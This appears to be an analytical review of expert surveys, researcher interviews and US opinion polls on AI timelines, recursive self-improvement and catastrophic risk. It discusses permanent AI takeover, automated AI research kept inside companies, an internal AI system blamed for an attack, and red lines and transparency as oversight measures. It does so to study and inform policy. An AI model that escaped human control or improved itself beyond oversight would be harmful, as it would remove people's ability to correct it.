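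The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to keep up with events by putting new questions to the same people in regular waves over three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts in that round: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and a large group from the US public. Economists and policy researchers together outnumber computer scientists by more than two to one, so the sample differs greatly from that of the 2023 survey.

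Panelists give written reasons for their numerical forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. They found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts predicted far less progress than AI company leaders did when they spoke of imminent superintelligence.

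In one of its first questions, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario happening, though the question had asked about the panel's choices. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* repeated that reading.

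Predicting what share of the panel will call progress rapid is different from estimating the probability that it will be rapid. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel calls it rapid. Both could answer 23%, though only the second thinks rapid progress is a real possibility. After criticism from a writer known as titotal and others, the institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

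Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots can load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors, speaking personally, replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, so someone who expected stagnation could still pick "slow". The complaint about software is weaker now. By early 2026, METR had estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% success, so AI may already have been close to the software part of the scenario, with almost five years left.

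Wave 4, in November and December 2025, was about AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute chose the questions to learn about the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion, according to its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One question was about the value of leading AI companies per employee, which was $14.2 million. The median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. If AI took over most of the research, these companies could grow enormously without hiring, so a rise of 40% in five years would be surprisingly small. The typical expert therefore does not seem to have expected an intelligence explosion this decade.

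### When experts expect human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 rose in the nine months to Wave 8, which ran in April and May 2026. The forecasts used a ten-level scale that places electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. On average, experts gave level 10, the closest level to a singularity, an 11% chance.

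The same wave asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The definition required a system that people can buy, that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, and that costs no more than five times as much as their labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

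The dates are conditional on AGI being developed at all, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 50%), not 50%. The chance is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches one half some time in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians don't multiply exactly. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

The chance doesn't reach 50% until the 2050s, much later than the dates companies talk about, but a 20% chance within 13 years is high enough for governments to plan for.

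### The chance of a catastrophe

Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about the danger most directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. That would be more than 800 million people today. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe, first assuming slow progress by 2030 and then assuming rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These were the median expert's answers:

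| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the long-run risk five times as high and the risk by 2030 about twelve times as high. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid, so AI would account for about two-thirds of the total, and nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes for the rest.

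The definition leaves out some of what people fear. A permanent AI takeover that left most people alive would not count, nor would a decline that killed people over several decades. The definition also includes some disasters that would come nowhere near extinction.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into action before a very large one. Smaller disasters seem likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. It is harder to predict whether governments would respond strongly enough. The Hugging Face attack helped prompt calls for a slowdown, but Congress has not passed a new law in response.

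Governments can move quickly, however. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't meet the terms of the question because Anthropic had already released the models.

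The median expert also gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Panelists who expected this said AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

Wave 10, in June and July 2026, covered the benefits of AI. The median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A person could reasonably give a 10% chance of catastrophe and still expect rapid AI progress to make most lives longer.

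The economic growth forecasts are more puzzling. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year recently. Experts put the chance of growth of 10% or more at only one in ten. Standard growth models predict much faster growth once AI can replace human labour. Either most experts think that slow adoption, regulation and physical limits would hold back even superhuman AI for twenty years, or they had trouble imagining the world the question described. If they had trouble imagining it, their catastrophe forecasts for that world also deserve less trust.

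### Would faster AI research transform society?

None of these waves included a question about whether automated research would set off an acceleration. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried asking about this in a 2025 pilot with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean that AI was advancing three times as fast.

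The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, almost the same as the experts' 20.5%. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about whether AI would become that capable, and much less about how it would affect research.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy consumption halving or doubling within a year and disasters on the scale of Covid. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they were asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration meant that AGI had arrived, and that AGI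 would greatly change energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether it implied AGI, and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

There were only 18 participants, so replacing a few of them could have changed these medians a great deal. The eight experts don't represent the field, because METR chose them for experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it implies that these groups would disagree about whether the public should expect an upheaval even if someone proved that AI research was about to accelerate.

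### How the choice of experts changes the answer

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading people in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%. The median year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033.

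| Group | Event | Median chance |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI authors, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
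| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

Some of the spread arises because the forecasts cover different events. One safety leader put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Some would not count a future as disempowerment if AI ran it in line with human values. But wording can't easily explain why the safety leaders' date for AGI is so early. Their definition covered more than 90% of all jobs, including manual work. That is in some ways harder to meet than the LEAP experts' definition, yet the safety leaders expected it to be met more than twenty years sooner.

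Selection is a better explanation. People who think AI is likely to soon cause a catastrophe have a strong reason to work on preventing one, while people who think it unlikely usually do something else. Safety leaders know the subject unusually well, but nearly all of them had decided that AI risk mattered before they were surveyed.

They may still be right, and the same objection applies in reverse to researchers who chose to build AI and would find it uncomfortable to believe their work was very dangerous. But a headline such as "experts give a 25% chance of human extinction or disempowerment" would be misleading without specifying which experts.

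### How accurate have the forecasters been?

The 2022 figures in the table come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks their forecasts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both underestimated progress in AI. Their records therefore give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction to the AI experts' 3%.

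Superforecasters have since raised their AGI forecasts considerably. In the tournament, they gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and about 20% by 2050, according to Hadshar's analysis of its forecasts about AI timelines. Superforecasters' answers in Wave 8 of LEAP imply a chance of more than 40% by 2050. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tournament's test was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree that AGI existed.

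Both groups have kept underestimating AI. In Wave 4, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. It did so by solving five of only 15 problems, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds.

The next forecast, in Wave 8, was a clearer miss. The median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The same experts expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 would take about 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months.

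AI's progress in mathematics was a bigger surprise. In 2025 an AI system from Google DeepMind scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In LEAP's Wave 2, which followed, experts forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Optimists cited the Olympiad result. One mathematician replied that Olympiad problems are meant for gifted school students to solve in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

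That difference is real, but AI overcame it in less than a year and a half. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Some of the low forecasts for 2027 reflected the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so this result alone would not show that the experts were badly calibrated. Together with the programming and time-horizon results, it suggests that they tend to underestimate AI progress.

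Company leaders have often made the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September, and only the Olympiad gold medal had come true. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed, as did Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and Amodei's was closer than "missed" suggests, since by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The best guess about the speed of AI progress is probably between the median expert's and the company leaders'.

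This record matters for catastrophe forecasts mainly because it is a reason to give rapid progress a higher probability. Suppose, for simplicity, that the world in 2030 will match either LEAP's slow scenario or its rapid one. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a 25% chance should put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. At a 75% chance of rapid progress, the risk is 8%. Underestimating the speed of AI progress could therefore halve a person's overall estimate, even if both conditional forecasts were right.

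The record does not show whether those conditional forecasts are right. A benchmark score depends on what a model can do, but a catastrophe also depends on whether people notice the danger, whether their defences work and whether they can recover. The superforecasters underestimated the technology, but they may also have been too pessimistic about how well people would respond, so their doubts about extreme events may still be correct.

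Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to long-range or conditional forecasts. A study of about a million forecasts found that they generally matched how often events happened, but with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026)). The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well these systems do on conditional ones. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, or ever if it assumes a scenario that never happens. For now, experts' reasons are a better guide than their scores to how seriously to take their forecasts.

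## Interviews: why AI researchers disagree about an intelligence explosion

Surveys seldom record the reasons for people's predictions. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the prospect of AI doing AI research. Seven worked at frontier developers, and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, most of them PhD students, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two were at nonprofits.

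About one in seven of the 182 people invited took part. Field and colleagues found seven of them through papers on self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, some from a training programme in AI safety. They asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them, which helped bring in sceptics. But nearly everyone had some connection to the subject, so the counts don't show what share of all AI researchers holds each view.

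Field alone devised the categories for sorting the answers, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. For some questions, Anthropic's Claude classified each person's position from an anonymised transcript. Any count could be off by a few people.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which appeared in 18 transcripts, was that it would make every other AI risk arrive sooner. Seventeen interviewees worried that institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

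Yet 16 of the 25 transcripts contained technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about computing power. Since 20 interviewees considered automated research an urgent risk, at least 11 must have held both views. The two are compatible because research that went only three times as fast would leave much less time to fix a dangerous system, even without an explosion.

### Ideas, code and experiments

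Fifteen interviewees distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the first to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. AI models also tend to learn what is typical of their training data, and breakthroughs are by definition atypical. Two others thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would have trouble rejecting the bad ones.

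A scientist at a frontier developer saw the same problem as a threshold, and argued that human time will stop limiting progress once a model can reliably judge its own answers. If so, research could speed up quite suddenly after a period when AI seemed stuck.

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports earlier interviews with eight researchers. All expected automation over the next five years to come mainly from engineering tasks, such as writing and debugging code. Two thought AI agents would be able to run experiments from a plain-language description, which could automate at least half of their current work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and the remaining four were in between. One considered a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

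The optimists were closer to right about coding. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of the code at Anthropic. Owen's interviewees also said that forming hypotheses takes much less time than implementing them. AI could therefore speed up research considerably before it had good ideas of its own. Jack Clark of Anthropic similarly concluded in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that what was needed to automate the engineering already existed, but that automating the creative part still depended on models improving further.

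Even AI that could do all of a researcher's work would have to wait for experiments to finish. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while its computing power kept growing at the usual rate. This would multiply the company's research labour by 900, but the interviewees estimated that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast. Most thought the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments had already built up for lack of computing power.

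These estimates put λ, the growth model's exponent for how much extra research effort helps, roughly between 0.10 and 0.44, since 900^0.10 is about 2 and 900^0.44 is about 20. With λ that low, progress would keep accelerating only if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quite slowly.

Forethought acknowledges that its five interviewees best represent researchers who expect fast progress. Even these interviewees expected little progress relative to the amount of extra labour, which supports the sceptics. But the copies in the scenario were only as able as the employees they replaced, and a twentyfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into six months.

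### Why companies and universities disagree

In the 2025 interviews, researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies also said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged it.

Company researchers attribute the disagreement to first-hand experience. A former employee of one developer said that people inside the labs remember that the arguments for why progress would stop "just turned out to be false". Another interviewee thought academics were less well informed about this than many politicians.

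Sceptics point out that AI companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Several interviewees also said that people who believe in rapid progress leave universities for companies that offer higher pay and bigger research budgets. The companies would therefore be full of believers even if their internal evidence were unremarkable.

Academics also face pressures. A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture and that people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared losing their funding. If they are right, academics' public silence is poor evidence that they have considered the idea and rejected it.

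Because the interviews were anonymous, deliberate hype and fear of ridicule are less likely to explain what people said. Self-selection and experience are harder to separate. The four former employees of frontier developers provide a small test. If experience alone were enough to convince people, they should have agreed with current staff, but their views were mixed. Four people are too few to settle the question, and people who leave may differ from those who stay.

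The divide between academics and company researchers is also far from complete. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a company scientist expected gradual change and disliked the "all or nothing" view of self-improvement. By September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other academics had co-written *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

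There is much less evidence about other countries. A professor from China said that people there, including users of the social network Weibo, thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. Interviewees with knowledge of Germany and Britain described similar scepticism. Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative. If the professor is right about the companies, American developers may be racing against rivals with a different aim, but one person's impression from 2025 is a weak basis for policy on China.

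### Secret systems and red lines

A company with an AI that can do AI research might gain more from using it than from selling it. One former employee suggested that $100,000 of computing could do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. Selling the system would also help competitors. But a startup founder argued that the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, which requires showing investors that revenue is growing.

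According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to keep such systems increasingly for internal use. In the detailed results, of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep the systems internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Even with the six mixed answers added to the ten, the total is only 16, not 17. The detailed figures are a safer guide, and they suggest that half of those who gave a clear answer expected internal use.

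In some of the mixed answers, a company keeps its best model and sells a cheaper one trained to imitate it, which may be the most likely outcome. But a model kept inside the company can still do harm outside it. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) notes that the OpenAI system behind the July attack was for internal use only.

The interviewees were divided over "red lines", fixed limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A precise limit, such as a 40-hour time horizon, is easier to enforce, but a model could reach it without an explosion being near. Vaguer limits, such as a ban on "autonomous self-improvement", are closer to the actual worry but give inspectors little to measure. One company researcher called checking compliance "a nightmare", and another thought any threshold chosen now would look silly later.

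Still, a former company researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule makes it harder for a company in a hurry to argue that its case is an exception.

Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked. Popular proposals included requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research, and giving outsiders more knowledge of companies' internal systems. Field later suggested that the US government should also hold regular anonymous interviews with company researchers, to learn what they expect independently of their employers' public statements.

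Transparency is a good first step because nobody can enforce a limit on systems they can't see. But a report doesn't enforce a limit, and companies may withhold the most useful information, as Anthropic did when METR assessed its research.

### Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI models' poor ability to learn limited their usefulness, but he announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match or exceed the best experts in every field by 2030.

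The main reason was AI's progress in mathematics, from models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to one that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Toby Ord had objected that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but replies that AI solved the problem without those abilities.

Patel adds that AI research depends less on asking deep questions than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas AI companies will use any method that improves training, so trying thousands of combinations of known ideas could lead to progress. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, may be an example. Patel says the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier.

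This is a good reply to the claim that automating AI research requires a machine with genius. It is a weaker reply to the objection that computing power is scarce, because checking a proof usually takes much less computing power than training a model to see whether an idea works.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is choosing a measure of progress that AI can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that researchers already have measures such as pretraining loss and could add others, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. Pretraining loss is a questionable example because it did not match broader capability scores in 2026.

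Patel also cites figures from the companies. Among OpenAI's researchers, the top 10% of AI users went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures suggest very fast adoption, but they don't measure research output.

Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). They disagreed mainly about how likely a software-only intelligence explosion is. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak for much confidence and gave such an explosion a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. He also thought full automation of AI research was slightly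 more likely than not in 2027, while Erdil's median date for it is 2040.

Erdil is the more sceptical of the two despite working for a frontier developer, so a person's employer doesn't reliably predict their view. Both thought their disagreement mattered less than it might seem, because society needs a serious plan even at Erdil's odds.

### Which milestones has AI reached?

The 2025 interviewees also named developments that would change their minds or signal rapid acceleration.

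| Milestone | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Top scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Reached in 2025 |
| A 40-hour time horizon | Roughly reached |
| An AI trains another model with little human help | Reached in a basic form |
| Companies keep their most advanced systems internal | Partly reached |
| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | Not demonstrated |
| AI reliably judges research ideas | Not reached |
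| AI becomes about equally capable in every field | Not reached |

Field lists the Olympiad result among the milestones passed since the interviews, but one interviewee had already mentioned it as recent. The time horizon is a better test of the predictions. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's estimate for GPT-5, a leading model when the interviews began, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success. One company scientist guessed that the horizon would reach 40 hours in early 2027, after about five more doublings of four months each. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take people about a working week by November 2026, slightly earlier than the scientist guessed.

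Field cites a system built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an example of AI that trains another model. An agent changes the training code, trains a model, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. This meets the milestone in a basic form, but the interviewee who proposed the milestone had in mind a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

The tenfold gain in productivity is much harder to check. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave people a randomly assigned AI model and eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a 1.8-fold speed-up over another AI model, so for Fable 5 to make people ten times as fast as they would be with no AI, Opus 4.6 would already have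 had to make them about 5.6 times as fast, far more than METR found in its trials of earlier tools.

The interviewee who suggested the tenfold milestone also wanted someone to measure AI's effect directly inside a frontier developer. METR has now tried this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration there. But the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models.

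AI has made the least progress on the milestones that depend on judgment. A researcher at a large technology company said an intelligence explosion would seem closer if models got better at evaluating ideas in fields they had not trained on. Models still judged poorly in the November 2026 tests by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America reported that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters this weakness on open-ended tasks was no surprise.

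## Opinion polls: what the public fears and wants

Most Americans now tell pollsters that they worry about AI, and many think it could end humanity. Yet very few make it a political priority, and when people describe their worries in their own words, they seldom mention AI escaping human control. The polls are good evidence that the public is uneasy and wants safeguards, but they are a much less reliable guide to how likely people think a catastrophe is, because changing the question can double or halve the answer.

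### The autumn polls of 2026

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, a danger that doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

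Quinnipiac also asked what US companies should do about the pace of AI development, offering four options. Thirty percent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though this was not the most common worry.

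The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, which the London firm Public First conducted online from 13 to 15 September. Sixty-three percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity: 17% thought it "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Asked to choose between two policies, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the possible benefits.

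Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that another 22% saw very little risk or none. The headline overstates the result, since someone can think a risk is moderate without being terrified of it. The timing may also have raised the level of concern. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown the day before the interviews began, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives".

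The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 points. NORC recruits its panel by random sampling instead of using volunteers, which makes this one of the more trustworthy polls on the subject.

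The AP-NORC poll found more support for keeping AI under human control than for competing with China, which some politicians give as a reason for America to hurry. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Republicans considered competing with China more important than Democrats did.

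Respondents rated these goals separately, so nobody had to give up one for another. A Fox News poll of registered voters did make people choose. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten preferred a careful approach that would manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Careful development is hard to oppose, though, and support for it might fall if respondents were explicitly told that China could build the most powerful systems first.

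### How the question changes the answer

Between 2023 and 2026, estimates of how many Americans fear that AI will end humanity ranged from 9% to 73%:

| Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 10 years is at least moderately likely | 9% |
| April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 50 years is at least moderately likely | 22% |
| Spring 2023 | AI is very or somewhat likely to cause extinction (no time limit) | 44% |
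| May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | I am concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The first three figures come from within a few weeks of one another, so the eightfold difference should not be read as a rise in fear. The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 adults to test whether the results of a recent YouGov poll would hold under different wording. YouGov had set no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the very distant future. With a 50-year limit the share fell by half, and with a 10-year limit it fell to less than a tenth of the population. The two pollsters also used different answer scales, so the time limit may not explain the whole gap.

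The highest figure comes from a question about concern, and people can be concerned about a disaster they think is unlikely. The phrase "potentially threaten" also covers dangers that people manage to overcome. The 63% from Politico is ambiguous too, because respondents could take a "moderate" risk to mean 5% or 50%.

The available answers matter just as much when pollsters ask whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected more harm in their daily lives and 34% more good. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 57% thought the costs outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite. But in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), respondents could also answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Only 39% said it did more harm, and 9% said more good.

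Even a short description of AI may affect a poll's result. In early 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from it. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question about two months later and got 48%. It also offered more gradations of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way did not have to choose the middle answer.

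A "not sure" option probably has less effect on answers about the pace of AI. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that included one. In that survey, 63% said the pace was too fast, 19% said it was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. The AP-NORC figures for the first three answers were 64%, 27% and 8%. Since the share saying "too fast" was almost identical in the two polls, most people who give that answer seem to mean it.

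Support for a ban is less solid. In September 2026 the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligence. The news site Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Voters could only support or oppose the bill.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows that support for an AI ban can depend on the alternative. The institute, which favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and had them choose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's beat having no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Many people who support a ban apparently do so because they oppose having no rules, and would prefer something milder. Likewise, 57%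 would ban a local data centre built without AI-specific rules, but only 38% would ban one built with safeguards.

Its results on oversight were steadier. A majority supported federal oversight of advanced AI in each of eight differently worded questions, with support ranging from 59% to 78%.

### Polls that name superintelligence

Few pollsters have asked about superintelligence directly, and many of those who did had a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute, for example, campaigns on this issue and published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. In the survey, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it developed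 as quickly as possible.

Respondents first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, then answered questions about both benefits and risks. This is a reasonable way to ask about something unfamiliar, but the answers show what people think after reading a briefing written by the institute. The institute also found that two-thirds of adults saw at least a 61% chance of "significant harm to humanity" from advanced AI developed without proper safeguards. Because that forecast assumes an alarming condition, headlines shouldn't present it as the public's estimate of the risk.

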